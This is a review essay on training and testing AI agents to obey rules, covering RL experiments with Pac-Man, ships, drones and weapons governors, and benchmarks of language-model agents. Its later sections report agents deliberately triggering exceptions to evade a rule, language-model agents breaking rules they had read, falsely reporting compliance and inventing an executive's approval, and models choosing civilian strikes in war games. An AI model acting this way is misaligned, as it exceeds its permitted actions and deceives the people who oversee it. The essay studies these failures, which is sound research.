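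The test was a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, played on a five-by-three grid with one ghost moving at random. Pac-Man gains 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches him. After he eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue and he can eat it for 200 points. The rules require Pac-Man to be "benevolent". Under these rules, eating a person is not benevolent and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the prover must derive that eating the blue ghost is forbidden.

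After 9,000 training games, an ordinary agent ate an average of 0.85 ghosts per game over 1,000 test games and won 68.5% of them. The two agents trained with the rules learned identical policies, eating 0.14 ghosts per game and winning 82% of games. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, these two agents behaved exactly like the ordinary one, so the training responded to exceptions.

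A sixth of the violations remained, even though one of the agents put avoiding violations ahead of everything else. When a supervisor also blocked forbidden moves during the test games, the rate fell to 0.001 ghosts per game and wins rose to 86.3%. Lawful moves must have been available nearly all the time, so the trained policy had failed to choose them. Blocking moves without training on the rules also eliminated the violations, but that agent won only 46.6% of its games.

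In a larger maze with two ghosts, the estimates depended on hand-picked features of the game. One feature counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. When the rules permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one, the agent still avoided both. With separate features for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

### Strict priority and the car that stays in the garage

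In the larger maze, the agent trained with strict priority stayed on its starting square, where it had no chance of breaking a rule. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the similar example of a self-driving car that stays in the garage because every trip carries some risk of a collision.

Neufeld's version of strict priority includes a threshold that could prevent this, although it was zero in the experiments. With a threshold of 0.1 expected violations, the agent would treat all actions at or below that level as equally good and choose among them by reward. The car could then leave the garage. But the test counts only future violations, so a car that had just broken a rule would get the same allowance again.

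Strict priority also gives little guidance when every available action breaks a rule. In the 2022 design, each forbidden action receives the same penalty. If the actions are also equally likely to lead to later violations, the agent chooses among them by reward, which was supposed to come last. The agent may also ignore duties that arise only after a breach, such as a driver's duty to stop after hitting someone. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and Neufeld acknowledges that the design can't handle them properly.

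When two rules conflict, an agent that follows the one with priority is not penalised for breaking the other. Neufeld thinks this is right for a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. It is less appropriate when the agent caused the conflict. A ship that could avoid incompatible duties to two other vessels by slowing down early would have no incentive to do so.

Later work addressed these gaps by giving each rule its own penalty. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes violations in temporal logic, which can express deadlines and duties that arise from a breach. People still had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. A year later, their *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* treated each rule as a separate objective and used an algorithm to compute the smallest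 penalties that enforce a given ranking of the rules. The paper proves that the resulting policy minimises violations of the highest-ranked rule, then of the next, and so on, though violations further in the future count for less.

In their example, a merchant must reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. The only route runs through one such area. With only the rule about danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both rules, it went through the unavoidable area but kept out of another one, where it could have collected more goods. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the lower-ranked rule had the larger penalty. Penalties computed this way depend on what they have to outweigh over a whole journey, so they don't measure how important each rule is. The computation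 took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two rules on a small map.

That calculation is impractical for the large environments in which agents need neural networks, so in the 2026 paper Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties instead. They ran 100 trials for each set of rules, with penalties between 50 and 5,000, and kept the combination with the best overall result. Choosing the size of the punishment was again a large part of the work, although the proof four years earlier had shown that the size was irrelevant. They also relaxed the strict ranking, so that each rank counts ten times as much as the one below it. An increase of one percentage point in one rule's violation rate is then acceptable if the rate for the rule ranked just below it falls by more than ten points.

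One of their tests required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reached 100, while a lower-ranked rule forbade him to eat any. The best he could do was eat exactly one per game. An agent trained with PPO came close, missing the deadline in 3.6% of games and eating 1.03 ghosts on average. With the same penalties, an agent trained with a different algorithm, DQN, missed the deadline in 41% of games, ate only 0.09 ghosts on average and won just 18% of the time. It broke neither rule in at least half of its games, which is possible only if it played so badly that its score never reached 100.

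A relaxed ranking lets the car leave the garage, but it also permits trade-offs that the law may not. The ban on targeting civilians has no exception for an attacker who commits fewer minor breaches in return. But the law doesn't forbid every action with a remote chance of leading to a violation, or nobody could lawfully drive. A designer who wants to treat a ban as absolute still has to decide how small a risk the agent may ignore, and that number is rarely in the text of the rule.

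## How often do trained agents still break the rules, and does blocking forbidden actions work better?

Whatever risk a designer accepts, someone has to measure how often the agent actually breaks its rules. Some researchers count violations during training, which matters most if the agent learns in the real world. Others count them in new tests after training, which gives an operator a better idea of how the finished policy will behave.

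### Falls during training

In an early study of violations during training, published in 2022, Thomas and colleagues tested Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", a humanoid and the running cheetah. Each robot received a reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort, and a violation ended the run. The standard versions of three of these tasks also give a bonus for staying upright, but the researchers removed it so that the task reward alone would not teach the robots to avoid falls.

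They compared their algorithm with six others.

| Method | How it deals with violations |
|---|---|
| MBPO | Learns dynamics models in the same way but has no penalty |
| MBPO with bonus | Also earns the bonus for staying upright |
| Recovery RL | Switches to a backup policy when the estimated risk is high |
| Lagrangian relaxation | Adjusts a penalty to keep the estimated risk within a limit |
| SQRL | Adjusts a penalty and also rejects risky actions |
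| RCPO | Subtracts a penalty that depends on the estimated risk |

Each algorithm ran five times on each robot, with different random settings. Thomas and colleagues plotted reward against total violations so far. Their algorithm earned rewards similar to or higher than those of the four methods without a dynamics model, and committed a fraction of the violations. They show violations as curves, not exact counts, so the size of that fraction is hard to state.

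Part of this advantage may come from practising mostly inside learned models rather than from the penalty. An agent that does this needs fewer steps in the environment, so it has fewer chances to fall. But MBPO also learned quickly and committed more violations, so the penalty does seem to have prevented some. Even the MBPO agent was discouraged from falling, since a fall ended the run and all further reward.

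The totals include the robots' early attempts, so they don't show how often a fully trained robot falls. Five runs per algorithm is also a small sample, though more would have been slow because each run took up to 72 hours on a graphics processor.

### Three ways to train a ship

In 2024, Krasowski and Althoff tested encoded versions of the collision regulations at sea, which are closer to a legal duty. They also measured the finished policies, but their tasks are too different from the robot tasks to show how much the 2022 results have improved.

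In the study, each agent steers a simulated 175-metre container ship towards a goal about 4.5 kilometres away while another ship approaches on a collision course. The study generated 2,000 such encounters and kept 30% of them for testing. It used PPO to train ten copies of each of three agents, for three million steps per copy. All the agents lost 50 points for a collision.

- The baseline agent had no reward or penalty for following the traffic rules.
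- The rule-reward agent also lost points depending on the other ship's distance, bearing and speed.
- The masked agent had the same rewards as the rule-reward agent, but could choose only actions that a checker had verified as compliant.

Action masking restricts the masked agent by removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy would hold course with 50% probability, turn gently to starboard with 30% and turn hard to starboard with 20%. If holding course would break the duty to give way, the program sets that probability to zero and scales up the other two to 60% and 40%. In the ship experiment, the policy chose from seven accelerations and seven turning rates. When a collision was imminent, an emergency controller took over.

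After training, Krasowski and Althoff also tested the baseline and rule-reward agents with the checker switched on. These are the results for the generated encounters.

| Agent | Checker | Goals reached | Runs with a collision | Violations per run | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 566 s |
| Rule-reward | Off | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 544 s |
| Baseline | On | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 678 s |
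| Rule-reward | On | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 702 s |
| Masked | On | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 647 s |

Of the three agents as trained, only the masked one had no violations. Switching on the checker removed every violation by the other two as well, so the compliance came from the checker. The masked agent had trained with the checker and learned to reach its goal despite the restrictions, but the other two reached the goal only about half as often once the checker was on. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the checker led these two into situations they had rarely or never met in training. In Neufeld's Pac-Man experiment, blocking also worked much better on an agent that had trained with the rules.

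The experiment didn't test the masked agent with its checker off, so it doesn't show whether that agent learned to obey the rules or only to choose well among permitted actions.

Krasowski and Althoff also built 49 test encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast. In each, they replaced one of the two ships with their agent.

| Agent | Checker | Goals reached | Runs with a collision | Violations per run |
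|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule-reward | Off | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Baseline | On | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-reward | On | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Masked | On | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

In these easier encounters, adding the checker after training reduced the goal rate by only two to five percentage points. The masked agent's goal rate did not differ significantly from that of either other agent with the checker on. An operator who expects mostly routine traffic might therefore lose little by adding a checker to an existing policy, but the generated encounters show that this can work very badly when many situations are critical.

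The collision figures for recorded traffic are weak evidence. Ten copies of an agent in 49 encounters make 490 runs, so 0.41% is two collisions. The generated encounters provide much stronger evidence, because the reported percentages work out to about 170 collisions in 6,000 runs for the rule-reward agent and none for the masked one.

### What the ship's violation counts measure

The checker and the violation count used the same encoded rules, so if the program worked as designed, the count with the checker on had to be zero, whatever the policy had learned. Krasowski and Althoff proved that the agent follows the encoded traffic rules, but they only observed that it never collided. The emergency controller steered for about 6% of the masked agent's time in the generated encounters, and for about 10% of the time when one of the other agents ran with the checker on.

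For the agents without a checker, the violation count rises by one for every ten-second step in which a stand-on ship fails to keep its course and speed, but by only one for an entire encounter in which a ship fails to give way. A stand-on ship that strays for two minutes therefore adds 12 violations. The rule-reward agent's lower average count in the generated encounters could come entirely from shorter lapses as a stand-on ship.

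The experiment also doesn't show that penalising violations fails. The rule-reward agent's penalty, taken from earlier research, depended only on where the other ship was and how it was moving, not on whether the agent had broken an encoded rule. A ship could therefore lose points while complying. The result is evidence against this rough substitute for the rules. Krasowski and Althoff would have needed a fourth agent to test the method in which a checker predicts violations and a program penalises them.

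The collision penalty may also be too small. The published settings give the ship 1.5 points per metre of progress, so the 50-point penalty cancels only about 33 metres of progress. A collision also ends the run, which adds to the deterrent, but adds much less when the ship is already near its goal. The program may have rescaled the distances in a way the formula doesn't show. If it didn't, a larger penalty might have reduced collisions without a checker.

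The guarantee for the masked agent depends on assumptions that often don't hold on real voyages. It requires at most two ships, both power-driven, perfect observation, open sea without fixed obstacles or traffic lanes, and an agent's ship that moves exactly as the equations predict. It also assumes that no collision-avoidance rule applies at the start, so the agent never takes over in the middle of an encounter.

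People also had to tune the encoded rules by hand so that a ship could always satisfy them. For example, the checker must detect a crossing early enough for the ship to give way before an emergency develops. Krasowski and Althoff have no proof that their settings always make the rules satisfiable, and suggest that a theorem prover could help.

### How a mask can interfere with learning

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that masking consistently speeds up learning and makes agents safer. In one example, a traffic-light controller can choose only legal signal changes. A mask suits this task well because the list of legal changes is short and explicit. In another, the mask applies to a car's lane changes but not its speed, so it could not enforce a speed limit. The paper also criticises driving studies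 that use fixed masks, which do not depend on the agent's current state. Such a mask could not encode a duty that depends on how an encounter began.

More recent evidence is less favourable. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, studied whether people can describe a trained policy as a list of rules. Liu initially also tried using such rules to guide training. A program derived them from the agent's own behaviour, so they had no legal content. If the agent had chosen the same action at least 70% of the time in one kind of situation, and at least eight times in total, that choice became a rule. The mask then removed every other action in that kind of situation.

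Liu tested this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 points. The mask was active in 36.7% to 74.4% of training steps, depending on the run. The table shows each trained agent's average score over 20 test games, with one row per random seed.

| Seed | Trained without the mask | Trained with it, rules on | Trained with it, rules off |
|---|---|---|---|
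| 11 | 500 | 182 | 128 |
| 29 | 131 | 294 | 365 |
| 43 | 154 | 500 | 218 |
| 71 | 130 | 387 | 238 |
| 101 | 201 | 149 | 80 |
| 149 | 500 | 96 | 486 |
| 211 | 500 | 403 | 121 |
| 307 | 500 | 161 | 165 |
| Average | 327 | 272 | 225 |

Three of the eight agents did better with the mask and five did worse, including all four that would otherwise have reached the maximum score. On average, the networks did even worse when Liu switched the rules off after training. But the agent with seed 149 did far better without them, because its rules had been overriding good decisions. A second task, Acrobot, was uninformative because every agent got the lowest possible score with and without the mask.

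Liu identifies two faults in the design but doesn't measure how much each contributed. One is that when the mask leaves only one action, that action's probability stays at 100% whatever return follows, so the agent learns nothing from that step. As a result, up to three-quarters of the steps couldn't directly improve the policy.

A mask that leaves several lawful actions doesn't have this fault, because the policy still has a choice to learn from. But many legal duties, such as stopping at a red light, leave only one option, and an agent that a mask always forces to stop may never learn to stop by itself. Liu's results suggest that this can happen. In test situations covered by a rule, the networks trained without a mask would have chosen the rule's action 89% of the time on average, and those trained with one only 68%. If the ship's masked agent had the same problem, it could start breaking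 the rules without its checker.

The other fault explains why, across eight runs and six rounds of updates, the program never dropped a rule or changed the action it required. It updated the rules every 50 games, using a running count of all the agent's actions, including those that the mask had forced. Suppose the agent pushed the cart left in 80 of its first 100 visits to some situation. That passes the 70% threshold, so the mask forces it to push left on the next 100 visits. The count is now 180 out of 200, or 90%, and the rule looks better supported. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from the mask.

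A learned violation detector could confirm itself in this way, but a rule taken from a statute can't, because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour for support. If a mask blocks every action the detector flags, nobody sees what those actions would have led to, so a false alarm can persist indefinitely. Designers could avoid this in a simulator by letting the agent take some of the blocked actions.

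### Better training at sea and on the road

Designers can also try to make the policy itself more reliable instead of relying on a mask. One obstacle is that dangerous encounters are rare. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei, Krasowski, Althoff and colleagues (2025) address this with a program that searches for encounters in which the ship breaks an encoded rule and uses them for training. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which can measure how close a manoeuvre comes to breaking a rule as well as whether it breaks one.

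In simulations with two ships on the open sea, this produced more relevant training encounters and more consistent compliance. It still does not guarantee compliance, and the agent can only practise the failures that the search finds.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a method close to penalising predicted violations. A neural network learns to turn images and language into driving controls. For each situation, the training program generates several slightly different actions and checks each one against a set of traffic rules. An action scores −1 for each rule it would break, +1 for each rule it would satisfy, and 0 for each rule that doesn't apply. The reward is the average over the rules that apply, plus a small bonus for the share satisfied. A separate penalty discourages actions that differ from what an expert driver did.

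Averaging makes a violation matter less when more rules apply. A car that runs a red light while satisfying one other rule has an average of 0, but if it satisfies nine others, the average is 0.8. The average also treats trivial and serious violations alike unless the designer adds weights. If the expert broke a rule in some situation, the imitation penalty makes the agent lose points for complying. This reward doesn't block forbidden actions, so the trained policy could still choose one.

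### Checking actions before the agent carries them out

A runtime governor acts later than a mask, after the policy or controller has proposed an action, and can block or replace that action. Designers can add a governor without retraining the system, but the ship results show that the system may then perform its task poorly.

Before a military robot can use lethal force, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor checks that no active prohibition applies and that at least one active obligation requires force. If either check fails, the robot continues its mission without attacking. The governor also estimates the harm to civilians and compares it with a table of acceptable harm for each level of military necessity. It stores the laws of war separately from the rules of engagement for each mission, and changing the stored laws requires two keys.

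Arkin demonstrated a prototype governor in simulation on an armed drone whose controller proposed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found an option that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

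These scenarios show that the program could apply its constraints, but they don't provide a violation rate. The prototype relied on targets being correctly identified, which Arkin assumed would become possible. The numbers for weapon effects and acceptable harm were hypothetical. The taxi scenario therefore shows only that the attack met the criteria in Arkin's table, not that it would have been lawful.

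Blocking is also not enough for duties that require an agent to act. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a governor that can order actions. The example is a robot that helps people with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme. Its nine rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each has a default duty and may have exceptions. For instance, if a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead.

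De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out which duty should apply in each. The governor chose the expected duty every time. Each decision took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for a care robot. Applying the rules took less than 2 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time was spent on processing and communication between programs. Operators can also replace the rules while the robot is running.

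The perfect score shows that the program applied the rules as written. A test program supplied the conditions directly, so the robot didn't have to work out from its sensors whether a patient was tired or in pain. The score also doesn't show whether the rules themselves are adequate. The last exception to the exercise rule suspends the session and calls a nurse if the exercises have caused a physical problem. De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to check for this only after it has offered encouragement, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary program. If that program failed, a robot could follow the rule perfectly and still respond too late to an injury.

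Four researchers in computing and related fields, who had all published on rules of this type, reviewed the set. They disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One saw it as a legal requirement, while two saw it as respecting the patient's autonomy. If experts can't agree on whether a rule comes from the law, testing whether the robot follows that rule can't show whether it complies with the law.

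### A governor that learns its judgements

Some governors use a learned model in place of written rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The model reads a description of a robot arm's task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score:

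risk = 0.6 × probability of unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely answer, and variance measures how far apart the two probabilities are. Because there are only two possible answers, the probability of "unsafe" determines both uncertainty and variance, and the score always rises with that probability. A threshold on the score therefore gives the same decisions as a suitable threshold on the probability alone.

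The model classified about 73% of the descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe descriptions (33%) and raised false alarms on 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). During training, its errors grew on the validation data but shrank on the training data, which suggests it was memorising examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter should miss fewer unsafe descriptions and raise more false alarms than this one did.

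A detector this inaccurate would also be a poor basis for a penalty. With the same error rates, the survey drone's expected penalty would be only about 4.6 points higher for crossing than for the detour, too little to outweigh the 8 points it gains by crossing.

### Combat simulations that report victories

Violation counts matter as much for rules of engagement as for traffic rules, but *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* reports none. Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the German armed forces, trained an agent to command a battalion in a simulated ground battle. They state that their method integrates rules of engagement. Their results cover how often the agent won and how quickly it reached harder levels.

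The method rewards the agent for copying a simple scripted commander that follows military tactics and doctrine. This guidance applies only in the first three of 12 levels, and its influence falls to zero as training continues. If the scripted commander followed any rules of engagement, the agent would therefore no longer be directly rewarded for copying them in the later, more complex battles. The simulation also uses action masking to block some actions, but the example Möbius and colleagues give is stopping the agent from referring to an enemy unit when none is visible, which is an impossible action rather than a forbidden one.

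With guidance, the agent won more often and reached the highest level in about a third of the training steps. An agent that won by ignoring a commander's directive would do just as well on these measures.

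## Why might compliance in simulation fail in use?

A survey drone that never enters the protected zone in simulation could still enter it on a real flight. Its satellite receiver might give a position that is wrong by 30 metres. A gust stronger than any in the simulator might carry it across the boundary. Or the drone might have learned in training to use an exception in the rule in a way the drafter never intended. These failures need different remedies, and a better simulator does little to prevent the last one.

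### Sensor errors

In a simulator, the rule checker has access to the drone's exact position and to which vehicles are ambulances. In use, software has to infer these facts from sensor data. Suppose the drone keeps its estimated position 20 metres outside the zone's boundary, and the error in that estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The drone will then be inside the zone on about 2.3% of passes, and a checker that uses the same estimate will record no violation on any of them.

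Training can allow for this. The simulator adds realistic errors to what the policy observes, while the checker tests the true simulated position. The policy then loses points for crossings it couldn't detect, so it learns to keep further away. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split between policy and checker in a simulated task where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. The policy received only small greyscale images, while the training program computed safety costs from the true state. The policy stayed within its safety limit in a test environment with different physics, but the experiment didn't test degraded images, such as those from a dirty lens.

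If the drone estimates its own uncertainty, it can widen its margin or call an operator when its position fix is poor. The estimate doesn't help when a classifier is confident but wrong, as it might be about an ambulance with mud over its emblem. A second sensor can catch some of these mistakes. If a camera and a radio beacon receiver each miss 5% of ambulances, and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%. In a valley where the same hills block the view and the signal, that figure could be close to 5% again. Neither sensor would detect a clinic that opened yesterday in an unmarked house.

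### Differences between the simulator and the world

Engineers often deal with an imperfect simulator by training the policy in many versions of it, each with different physical settings. This is called domain randomisation. For the drone, they might vary the wind, the weight of the camera and the strength of the motors.

This method usually limits the average number of violations over all versions, which can hide violations just as an average over flights can. Suppose the drone crosses the zone once per flight in five versions out of 100 and never in the others. Its average of 0.05 crossings per flight meets a limit of 0.1, but it will cross on every flight if the real valley resembles one of those five versions.

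Experiments by As and colleagues showed a gap of this kind on two real machines, a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. Their method, SPiDR, kept both machines within the limit. At each simulated step, it applies the same action in several versions of the simulator and measures how much the predicted next states differ. It multiplies this disagreement by a weight λ and adds it to the cost, much as CAP adds a penalty for uncertainty. In three simulated tasks, comparing eight or more versions was enough to keep the policies within the limit, and training took only slightly longer.

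The extra caution did little to reduce performance. The car earned more reward with SPiDR than without it, because the less cautious policies often overshot the target. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling, whereas another method with its default settings followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The samples were small, with five trials for each car policy and ten for each policy on the four-legged robot.

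The proof behind SPiDR rests on a bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × gap

The gap is the average difference between a simulated step and the real one, and L is the maximum rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state. When γ is 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small errors per step can matter.

Nobody can measure the gap between simulation and reality without data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. This works only if λ is large enough and reality isn't too far from the simulated versions. If every version leaves out the downdraught behind a ridge, they all agree there, and the penalty is far too small. However, in a simulated car race where the training simulator lacked effects present in the test environment, SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the limit.

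A bright-line rule causes a further difficulty because the immediate cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the protected zone, and no finite L covers that jump. To use the bound, a designer would have to make the cost rise gradually as the drone nears the edge, which would penalise some lawful flying.

### Testing a new policy on recorded flights

An operator who already has a safe policy in use can test its replacement without relying on the simulator. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use records of the old policy to estimate, before the new one takes any real action, how often it would break the rules.

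Suppose that at one point in the valley the old policy turns towards the zone on 10% of flights, and the new one would do so on 20%. Each recorded flight with that turn then gets a weight of 2, and each flight without it gets a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A flight's weights for successive actions are multiplied together, and the weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the new policy's average cost in the real valley. The new policy passes the test only if an upper confidence bound on that average cost is within the limit.

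An operator who keeps testing new policies will probably approve an unsafe one by chance eventually. The method, called Dejavu, therefore divides a fixed error budget among all future tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares keep shrinking and never total more than the budget. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was already unsafe. Under the method's assumptions, the chance of ever deploying a policy that exceeded the limit was therefore at most 10%.

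Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. One task set a speed limit of 3.21 metres per second for a simulated running robot, and another penalised a robot for entering any of 16 hazard areas. Dejavu met its guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe, including SPiDR. Dejavu had one advantage over SPiDR, as it could collect up to 10 million steps of data in the target environment, while SPiDR used none. However, the researchers had to tune SPiDR's caution for each environment. The target environments were also simulators, so Dejavu has not yet been tested on a real machine.

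The test also needs a lot of data when the limit is strict. Suppose the drone incurs 1 point of cost for each step inside the zone, γ is 0.99, the program caps the weights at 2, and the test may wrongly approve a policy 1% of the time. According to the paper's lower bound, approving a policy with a true cost of 0.5 against a limit of 1 would take at least 3,700 recorded flights on average. With a limit of 0.01, it would take more than 180,000, even for a policy that never enters the zone. No number of flights would be enough for a limit of zero, so Dejavu, like CAP, is a poor fit for an outright ban.

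The test's guarantee also holds only if the weights never exceed the cap and conditions stay the same, so a test on summer flights doesn't guarantee compliance in winter. The records must be accurate too. If the receiver reported the drone as outside the zone every time it crossed in, the records would contain no violations, and the test could approve a policy that regularly enters the zone.

### Obeying the rule but defeating its purpose

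Alcaraz calls it "norm avoidance" when an agent formally follows a norm but gets around its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. Suppose the rule lets the drone enter the protected zone when its battery is too low for the detour. The drone could learn to hover at the start of each flight until the exception applies, then take the shortcut. If it loses 3 points by hovering and gains 8 from the shortcut, it gains 5 points overall without breaking the encoded rule.

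A larger penalty would change nothing, because the checker would never apply it. Varying the simulations wouldn't help either, because the agent could use the exception in all of them. Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, but an agent can do both at once.

The drafter can rewrite the exception to exclude emergencies the drone caused itself, but only if somebody has thought of that gap. A more general test compares how often the exception applies to an agent trained with the rule and to one trained without it. If the battery runs low on 40% of flights with the rule and 1% without it, the first agent's policy is probably causing the emergencies. This test doesn't require anyone to guess the trick in advance, but it would miss a trick that doesn't change how often the exception applies. Alcaraz considers norm avoidance by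 people difficult, if not impossible, to prevent, and aims only to mitigate it in reinforcement learning agents.

### Language models that read the rule and break it

A language-model agent carries out tasks by generating text and computer commands. It can read a rule as ordinary text, so programmers don't have to translate it into conditions on data. It might even recognise that draining a battery on purpose defeats the point of an exception, but it may still not follow a rule it understands.

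*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, a research grant payment had only one of the two signatures it needed. The written procedure allowed a special payment route only for re-sending money that a bank had returned. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice. After the second reminder to continue, it noted that the route was for returned payments, used it anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user had stated the same rule in the request, the model kept to it through six reminders.

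The benchmark has 97 such scenarios, each with two variants, set in seven fictional organisations. The agent works alone, and everyone who could approve an exception is away, so it can comply only by doing part of the job, stopping and reporting back. A program checks the tool logs and the server's final state to determine whether the agent changed something the rule protected.

Lee and colleagues ran 12 open models, which anyone can download, with and without what they call persistence. In the persistent runs, the agent had standing instructions to keep working until the task was complete, and the request ended with a similar sentence. If the agent stopped early, the program sent it back to work up to six times, with a message labelled as not coming from the user. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which selected models broke the rule.

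| Model | Rule in a document | Same, with persistence | Rule stated by the user | Same, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 | 89.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3 | 76.3 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 32.2 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

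The rule's position mattered more than persistence. An operator could therefore prevent many violations by repeating the rule in the request, which is practical for a few rules of engagement but much less so for a whole body of law.

Violation rates also varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B are similar in size, but with persistence one broke document rules about 12 times as often as the other. Inactivity doesn't explain GLM 5.3's low rate, because the model carried out the same action in 94% of control tasks where no rule forbade it. The differences may come from training, but the benchmark can't identify which part.

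Few of the violations happened because the agent never saw the rule. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Another language model examined a sample of 98 such violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. The sample covered only tasks on which the agent broke the rule with persistence but not without it.

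Some violations were still mistakes, since an agent can know a rule without realising that it applies to the item it is handling. In 37 of the 178 violations examined across both rule positions, the agent ran the forbidden command as a test or by accident. The most common route, with 52 cases, was using an emergency option after the normal one had failed. This resembles norm avoidance, but these agents did break the rule as written, because the conditions for the emergency option weren't met.

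The agents' own reports were unreliable. In 60 of the 178 cases, the final report falsely claimed compliance, and only 67 reports disclosed the violation. In one run, Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that the chief financial officer had never given, then relied on it to submit a regulatory return.

In half of the tasks where only the persistent agent broke the rule, it had received no reminder beforehand, so the opening instructions were enough to cause the violation. Sending the label alone, without telling the agent to continue, made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. The instruction to finish therefore seems to matter more than the extra turns.

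These rates are for tasks with no lawful way to finish, and they would presumably be lower in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues used a single software framework and no proprietary models. Their benchmark measures behaviour and doesn't test training with penalties. They also didn't test models trained to be persistent, which may behave worse. They cite an August 2026 OpenAI report on an incident in which agents trained this way rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

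### Language models that choose targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three language models in simulated wars. Each simulation had six unnamed nations, all controlled by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

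| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The first column counts a simulation as a breach if any of the six nations strikes a civilian target even once. The six nations could together take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 is about 1.4% of the maximum. That would still be an appalling record for a military staff. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely to breach the rule than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5, but the difference between those two could be due to chance.

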